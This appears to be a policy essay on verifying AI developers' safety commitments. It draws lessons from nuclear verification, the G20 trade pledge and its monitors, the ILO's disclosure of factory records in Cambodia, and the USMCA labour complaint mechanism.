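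Mauricio Baker, who later led the study of six layers of verification for AI agreements, compared nuclear and AI verification at length in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He was fairly hopeful about rules on AI that depends on thousands of specialised chips, arguing that with enough preparation the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. To prepare, he argued, engineers would need to develop ways of checking hardware that protect its owner's secrets, much as the INF sensor did, and governments should build an incomplete system early so that they could close its gaps when the political will appeared. The test-ban network is a good precedent for starting before a treaty is in force.

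Companies' commitments ought to be much easier to verify than states', because companies are subject to a government. The United States can subpoena OpenAI, a power it didn't have over Saddam Hussein. Courts can punish an evaluator who leaks a developer's secrets, and legislators can protect an engineer who reports a violation. The combatants Walter studied needed a foreign guarantor because they had no working government above them, but the US government could become the guarantor for American developers by passing a law.

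The US government might not be an impartial guarantor. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of China's has a reason to overlook a breach that keeps them ahead, and Washington was slow to act on treaty violations even by adversaries. But unlike a disarmed rebel army, a developer that pauses keeps its chips and staff, so it can start again if it learns in time that its rival has cheated.

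No common court or regulator would enforce promises between American and Chinese developers. Each government could guarantee the conduct of its own companies, but somebody would then have to inspect the governments, which would be as reluctant to admit inspectors as Britain was in 1932.

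## What monitoring did for trade and labour agreements

On 15 November 2008, as the financial crisis spread, the leaders of the G20 (nineteen large economies and the European Union) promised to raise no new barriers to trade or investment for twelve months. They also ruled out new export restrictions and any export subsidies that broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. An official told reporters at a briefing that the promise covered even barriers that WTO rules allow. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto keeps both the declaration and the briefing in its archive.

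The leaders renewed the promise for years. It is the trade agreement most like the AI commitments, because each government answered only for its own conduct and there was no stated penalty for breaking it. Governments also faced a similar temptation to break it, since a tariff on foreign steel saves jobs that their own voters can see and destroys jobs mostly abroad.

By the World Bank's count, 17 of the G20's 20 members had restricted trade in some way by March 2009, soon after pledging not to. GlobalCapital's *Trade barriers raised despite G20 pledge, report shows* noted that the leaders repeated the pledge despite evidence that they had already broken it.

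### Two ways of counting

The G20 leaders appointed their own witnesses, with the WTO reporting on their trade measures and the OECD and UNCTAD, two other intergovernmental bodies, reporting on investment. All three still report under a G20 mandate, according to their *Joint Summary on G20 Trade and Investment Measures* (2025). WTO staff gather new measures from governments and public sources, then ask each government to confirm what they found. They don't rule on whether a measure breaks the pledge.

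Global Trade Alert, an independent project based in Switzerland, started its own count in 2009. The count includes any government action that puts foreign firms at a disadvantage, such as a bailout for a domestic carmaker or a rule that ministries must buy local goods. The project's five-year assessment of the pledge, *What Restraint?*, drew on nearly 3,800 reports of government measures. Its main finding, according to the economics site VoxEU, was that G20 members had taken 1,527 harmful measures by the end of August 2013, or about 16 a year for each member.

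Official totals were much smaller. The Global Solutions Initiative blames this partly on G20 governments that didn't help to verify measures, and partly on governments that told the WTO late about their policies, especially subsidies. In 2017, so many G20 members failed to answer letters from the WTO's staff that the staff stopped reporting on general support for domestic firms, which in effect removed the whole category from the official count.

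The independent count is also flawed, because information arrives late. Suppose governments take 500 harmful measures every year, and monitors find 300 of them within the year and the rest over the next two. The count for the latest year will always be 40% below the true figure, so a minister can announce that protectionism is falling when it is not. Anyone who scores AI developers soon after a deadline may likewise miss breaches, which makes the developers look better than they are, or miss good conduct, which makes them look worse.

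The two monitors can also disagree about whether trade barriers are rising or falling. New G20 restrictions affected about $829 billion of trade in the year to October 2024, up from $246 billion, according to WTO figures in Agence Europe's *WTO observes increase in trade barriers in G20 countries*. Global Trade Alert's *G20 Trade Policy Factbook* (2024) found that harmful policies had fallen by about 2% that year. Both may be right, because the WTO's figure depends on how much trade each measure affects. One tariff on electric cars can therefore outweigh fifty small subsidies, though in a simple count it would be only one of 51 measures.

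IISD's *Did the protectionist dog bark?* compares the two monitors on how many measures they found and how well they could interpret them. The second monitor, which the promisers didn't appoint, was clearly useful, because without it nobody would have known how much the official count left out.

### Whether anyone held back because of it

The pledge may have done some good. The world economy shrank in 2009, but governments did not raise tariffs on anything like the scale of the 1930s. A trade minister who wanted to refuse the steel industry a tariff could point to the pledge and say that the WTO would publish the tariff within months. Simon Evenett, who leads Global Trade Alert, told GlobalCapital that an informal understanding might work better next time, because if governments broke binding rules during a systemic crisis, policymakers might stop attaching much value to rulings about them.

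His project's later figures give little support to that idea. G20 members took harmful measures more often in the years up to 2013 than at the start of the crisis, and VoxEU reports that they did worse than mid-sized trading nations that had never made the pledge. This comparison has a selection effect, because large economies have more money for bailouts and more power to tax foreigners through tariffs. The comparison still rules out the simplest success story, in which countries that promised and had monitors behaved better than countries that didn't.

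WTO rules, the obvious alternative explanation for the restraint on tariffs, can't explain why tariffs rose so little in countries like Brazil. Each WTO member has agreed to a ceiling for its tariff on each product, and a country that exceeds it can face legal retaliation. But many ceilings were far above what governments charged. Brazil's tariffs averaged under 14% at the time and its ceilings about 31%, so it could have more than doubled its tariffs without breaking a WTO rule.

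Supply chains may explain more of the restraint on tariffs in 2009 than monitoring does. A carmaker that buys gearboxes from abroad loses money when its own government taxes them, so it lobbies against the tariff. Fewer manufacturers had that reason to object in the 1930s. Governments in 2009 could also protect jobs by cutting interest rates, letting their currencies fall and spending borrowed money. All of this would have discouraged tariffs even without monitoring.

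The monitors probably did affect the form that protection took. Tariffs are published, so WTO staff can hardly miss them. A loan to a favoured company on generous terms is easier to overlook and to defend. If monitoring pushed governments from tariffs toward subsidies, it changed what they did without necessarily making them keep their promise. Similarly, village officials in Java seem to have shifted toward hiring relatives when auditors were checking the gravel.

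The WTO's *Large increase in new tariffs but also measures to ease global trade* (2025) reports that the value of world imports affected by new tariffs and other import measures rose more than fourfold in the year to mid-October 2025, to the highest level in over 15 years of monitoring. The trade site Alchempro reports that the share of G20 imports subject to accumulated restrictions rose from 12.9% to 22.0% in a single year. Much of this came from the United States, even though the monitors were as diligent as before and American manufacturers still had their supply chains. The WTO's appeals court had lacked enough judges to hear an appeal since December 2019, so a government that lost a case could block the result by appealing. Monitors recorded the breach in detail, but nothing stopped a powerful government from breaking a promise it no longer wanted to keep.

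### Reviews that stay out of court

The WTO also examines each member's trade policy as a whole, through the Trade Policy Review Mechanism, which dates from 1989. A review has four stages:

1. The government writes a report on its own policies.
2. The WTO's staff write a separate and usually much longer one.
3. Other members read both and send written questions.
4. All the members discuss the reports at a meeting, and the WTO publishes the reports and the minutes.

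The four largest traders go through this every three years, the next sixteen every five, and most others every seven.

The staff depend heavily on what governments disclose between reviews. Members must notify the WTO of things such as new technical standards, farm support and anti-dumping measures, and must report their subsidies every two years, but many don't. In a typical round, a large share of members miss the subsidy deadline, and a government that never files faces few consequences. The staff can search official gazettes and newspapers for missing information, but a subsidy provided through a provincial bank's lending is hard to find that way. This is the problem of completeness again, and in this case the verifier has no power to inspect.

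The agreement that set up the reviews does not allow them to be used as a basis for enforcing obligations or settling disputes. A government that wants to challenge a subsidy has to bring a separate case and prove it. The rule is meant to keep officials candid, because if a country could lose a lawsuit over an answer given in a review, its officials would answer through lawyers or say as little as they could.

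AI companies face the same choice. A developer will probably show an embedded evaluator more if the evaluator's notes can't later be used as evidence in a case under California's SB 53. The drawback is that a finding has no consequences unless someone else acts on it. When a rival relies on a promise, separating the review from the penalty makes sense only if a second procedure can impose one, as the WTO's courts could when they worked.

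### Grading the G20

The Toronto group that keeps the 2008 declaration also scores how well members carry out what they promise at each summit. Its analysts, many of them students, select some of the year's commitments and give every member 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. They then convert the average to a percentage, so an average of 0 becomes 50%.

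Suppose 12 of the 20 members get a 1, five get a 0 and three get a −1. The average is 0.45, which converts to 72.5%. Eight members fell short of the promise, but readers may take the score to mean that the G20 kept nearly three quarters of it.

The method is open and the analysts have applied it for many years, so it is easy to follow and dispute. Its weaknesses resemble those of the AI scorecards. The average depends on which commitments the analysts select, and leaders make many easy ones. With only three grades, a member that breaks a promise once can score the same as one that breaks it forty times, which is a serious defect when the promise is not to do something. As in the White House study, a member also gets full marks for a policy it had already planned.

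### Cambodia's garment factories

The evidence from Cambodia is much better, because publicity there stopped and later resumed. *Combining Global and Local Forces* (Polaski, 2005) describes how the scheme began. Polaski had been the State Department's senior official for international labour affairs until 2002, so she wasn't neutral, but she knew the details.

Cambodia exported almost no clothing in 1994 and nearly half a billion dollars' worth in 1998. American textile companies wanted limits on these imports, and American labour groups complained about conditions in the factories. The American and Cambodian governments responded with an agreement that began in January 1999. It set quotas on Cambodia's twelve largest categories of clothing exports to the United States, which the United States promised to raise each year if the factories substantially complied with labour law. The United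 States granted increases of 9% for 2000, 2001 and 2002, then 12% for 2003 and 18% for 2004.

The two governments needed someone to inspect the factories. Cambodia's labour inspectors earned about $28 a month, well below the garment workers' minimum wage of $45, and often took bribes from employers. Accounting firms such as KPMG offered inspections, but neither government thought private auditors were credible enough for a decision worth so much money. Instead, the governments turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, which had never inspected a private workplace and hesitated before agreeing.

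Under the first design, factories could choose whether to admit the inspectors, but the extra quota went to the whole country, so a factory did best by staying out and letting its competitors pay for the improvements. The Cambodian government fixed this by giving export quotas only to factories that took part. The ILO at first published only general results, gave the factories time to fix what the inspectors had found, and inspected them again. If a factory still hadn't fixed its violations, the next report named it.

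The global quota system expired at the end of 2004, which ended the reward. The programme continued to name individual factories until November 2006. In *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, Ang, Brown and colleagues used that change to estimate the effect of publicity on compliance. They had data from 1,154 unannounced inspections between 2001 and 2008, each covering about 405 points of law and working conditions.

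Ang and colleagues found that factories were about 25 percentage points more likely to meet a condition for the first time while the programme was naming them, or 45 points more likely when the researchers compared each factory only with itself. They looked at first-time compliance because overall compliance was a poor measure of the effect of naming. Factories met 83% of the conditions during the naming period and 89% afterwards, but compliance had been rising all along, factories seldom undid improvements such as a fire exit or a proper payroll, and newer factories arrived in better shape.

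Those figures probably overstate the effect. About two thirds of the observations from the naming period come from first inspections, which is also when factories recorded most of their first-time compliance. A fairer comparison looks at each inspection separately and uses only the months around the change, from June 2006 to May 2007. Its estimates imply that naming made a factory about 20 percentage points more likely to meet a new condition by its second inspection, but had no effect by the third. That pattern is plausible because the second inspection was the one that could get a factory named in a report.

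After the naming stopped, factories that supplied image-conscious brands kept improving, but more slowly. Compliance fell at factories without such a customer, though not to its original level, perhaps because some had found that better-treated workers made better clothes. All the factories lost the publicity at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and progress would probably have slowed anyway once they had fixed the easy problems. Even so, the difference between the two kinds of factory is what we would expect if publicity had substituted for a demanding customer.

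### Naming resumes

In March 2014 the programme began posting every factory's record on 21 critical issues online, including child labour, unlocked emergency exits and correct overtime pay. It also listed the worst performers, meaning factories whose average on a wider set of 52 issues was more than two standard deviations below the mean.

Robertson (2019), in *Lights On*, found that compliance on the 21 critical issues rose by 2.6 to 4.5 percentage points relative to other issues. Comparing issues with each other is a better design than a simple before-and-after comparison, because a recession or a new law would tend to affect both sets. But average compliance across all issues fell from 92% in 2014 to 89% in 2017, and the critical issues gained most relative to those on neither list. Factories had apparently moved effort toward the issues the public could see, which is close to Robertson's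 own reading.

The worst performers, which were named on the website, didn't improve, and their compliance fell by about 3.6 points relative to other factories. Many were small, had no well-known brand as a customer, and were at risk of closing. Publicity presumably has little effect on a company that has no reputation to protect and can't afford improvements.

Robertson's *Working Conditions, Transparency, and Compliance in Global Value Chains* found that compliance also improved in Jordan's garment factories after a similar programme published its results. He was an author of all three studies, so independent work would be welcome, but their findings fit well with the American evidence that press releases about one dangerous workplace made others safer.

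The leading AI developers are more like the factories that supplied famous brands, because they have customers, staff and investors who read the news. A small developer that releases model weights from a country with no interest in the matter is more like the factories on the list of worst performers. A developer with 21 published indicators and 300 unpublished ones will tend to work on the published ones, which is fine if those are well chosen.

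### A complaint with a tariff behind it

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) of 2020 has a scheme that relies much less on reputation. Its rapid response labour mechanism lets workers complain that one particular factory is denying them the right to organise or to bargain collectively, and lets the United States withdraw trade benefits from that factory's goods. Brookings (2026) describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

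1. Anyone can send a petition to a committee of American officials. The U.S. Department of Labor's *The USMCA* also gives a hotline for confidential tips.
2. The committee has 30 days to decide whether there is enough credible evidence.
3. If there is, the United States asks Mexico to review the case. Mexico has ten days to accept and 45 days from the request to finish.
4. If Mexico finds a violation, the two governments try to agree on a remedy.
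5. If they can't agree, a panel of labour experts can investigate and rule.
6. If the panel finds a violation, the United States can impose tariffs or penalties on the factory's goods. After repeated violations it can refuse them entry.

Some pressure on the factory starts before anyone has proved anything. At the third step, the United States usually stops the final customs processing of the factory's goods. IANS's *US seeks Mexico probe into workers' rights* (2026) explains that this is not an import ban. The goods still come in, but the importer doesn't know what duty it will finally owe, and a buyer with that problem will soon call the factory.

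A complaint under an earlier agreement with Central America took far longer than these deadlines allow. Unions complained about Guatemala in April 2008, and a panel rejected the case in June 2017 because Guatemala's failure to enforce its labour laws had not been shown to affect trade.

The United States brought two cases under the newer mechanism in 2021, four in 2022, twelve in 2023 and thirteen in 2024, according to Opportimes' *The United States increases surveillance of labor reform in Mexico* (2025). On 19 November 2026 it used the mechanism for the 54th time, against a maker of plastic goods and Christmas decorations in Chihuahua, according to El Economista's *EU activa el Mecanismo Laboral de Respuesta Rápida del T-MEC contra Polygroup* (2026). A union and eleven of the company's workers had filed the petition thirty days earlier.

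In nearly two thirds of the 32 USMCA labour cases that had ended by mid-2025, companies reinstated workers they had dismissed over union activity, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025). In eleven of the 32, workers got a new union or a new or revised contract, according to Brookings. At a General Motors plant with 6,500 employees, a new independent union negotiated an 8.5% raise.

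Nobody knows what would have happened at these factories without the mechanism, but it is hard to believe that so many companies would have rehired union organisers with back pay voluntarily. Two dismissed workers complained about Corporación de Occidente, a tyre maker in Jalisco, and in January 2026 Mexico concluded that the company had not denied anyone's rights. The company evidently still thought the customs dispute was worth settling, because it accepted a plan that offered twelve dismissed workers their jobs back or severance. ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a log kept by a trade compliance association, gives the dates.

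A penalty that works before a ruling can also hurt a company that did nothing wrong. The guarantor isn't neutral either. When the United States opened a case against a Yokohama tyre plant in September 2026, it mentioned in its announcement that the company had just closed a plant in Virginia and laid off nearly 600 Americans. *From Linkages to Disconnects* (2026) describes the mechanism as a labour rights tool that also serves to move production away from low-cost countries. Like the guarantors of peace agreements, a government with its own interest in a case may be more likely to act on its threat, but it will choose its targets with that interest in mind.

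The record has also become weaker in some respects. Most cases since 2023 have not produced a new union or contract, and half of the 32 concluded cases ended during Mexico's review, so it is unclear whether they count as a first offence. El Economista's *Concluye plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026) found that Mexico's labour ministry had reported a completed repair plan in only four of 52 registered cases, though many of the others never had a formal plan. Of the three panels that have ruled, two found violations and one decided that it had no jurisdiction. Three other cases have had no public result since the United States asked for panels in December 2024. Unions from all three countries complained in September 2026 about flawed investigations and slow panels, in the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Improved protections for labour rights must be included in the trade negotiations*.

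The American government estimates that about 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025, equal to less than 1% of Mexico's more than five million manufacturing workers. Other employers may have behaved better because they feared a case. Brookings suggests this fear helped an independent union organise a 3M factory that never faced a case, but finds no sign of a wider effect on Mexican wages.

### Publicity, rewards, penalties and complaints

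The schemes combine four features in different ways, and the AI arrangements have fewer of them.

| Scheme | Publicity | Reward for compliance | Penalty for breach | Complaints from those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 pledge | Yes, by country | None | None | No formal channel |
| Cambodia, 2001–2004 | Names after a second inspection | Larger export quotas | Loss of the increase | Inspectors went to the factories instead |
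| Cambodia, late 2006–2013 | No names | None | None from the programme | As before |
| Cambodia since 2014 | Results online | None | Perhaps lost orders | As before |
| USMCA labour mechanism | Yes, by factory | None beyond normal trade benefits | Loss of trade benefits | Yes, with a deadline for an answer |
| White House Accord | Whatever companies announce | None | None named | None |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and model reports | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Reports to the state, but only the attorney general can sue |

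Publicity is the feature AI commitments have most of. The Seoul commitments led companies to publish frameworks, trackers name the companies whose frameworks they grade, and METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, except for redacted material. The Accord provides much less publicity, because its auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Its companies could copy the ILO's sequence, in which the auditor reports privately, returns after a fixed period, and publishes whatever the company hasn't fixed. OpenAI already wants time to fix problems before its assessors publish them, but the ILO also made a second visit and was certain to name companies that still had problems.

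No AI commitment has a reward comparable to Cambodia's export quotas. The closest is in Europe, where companies that sign the Code of Practice can expect less paperwork in showing that they comply with the AI Act. The United States could offer something more valuable: protection from antitrust law, which developers want so that they can agree on limits to development. Congress could grant it one year at a time, only to companies whose verifiers had found them in compliance the year before. Limiting it to participants would also address free riding, as Cambodia's government did by refusing quotas to factories that kept inspectors out. Amazon and Microsoft, which are outside the Accord, would then have a reason to join.

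Voluntary promises carry penalties where a statute has adopted them, as SB 53 has, but its fines are tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue. The Mexican mechanism hurts more because it affects every shipment until the case is over. A government could do something similar by suspending new purchases of a developer's models while it investigated a credible complaint. It would need to move quickly to limit the harm to developers that turned out to be innocent.

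The AI commitments are weakest in their handling of complaints. A Mexican worker fired for joining a union knows it the same day and can name the manager who did it, but people put at risk by a skipped safety test don't know it was skipped. The best substitutes for them as complainants are employees, who may see the test being skipped, and rival developers, who lose sales if they keep their commitments while another developer cheats. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers and lets the public report serious safety incidents to the state, but it sets no deadline for a response. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law in February 2026, no official was required to say within 30 days whether the evidence was credible. Adding that deadline to the Accord would require an office to answer complaints, but no new inspectors or access to model weights.
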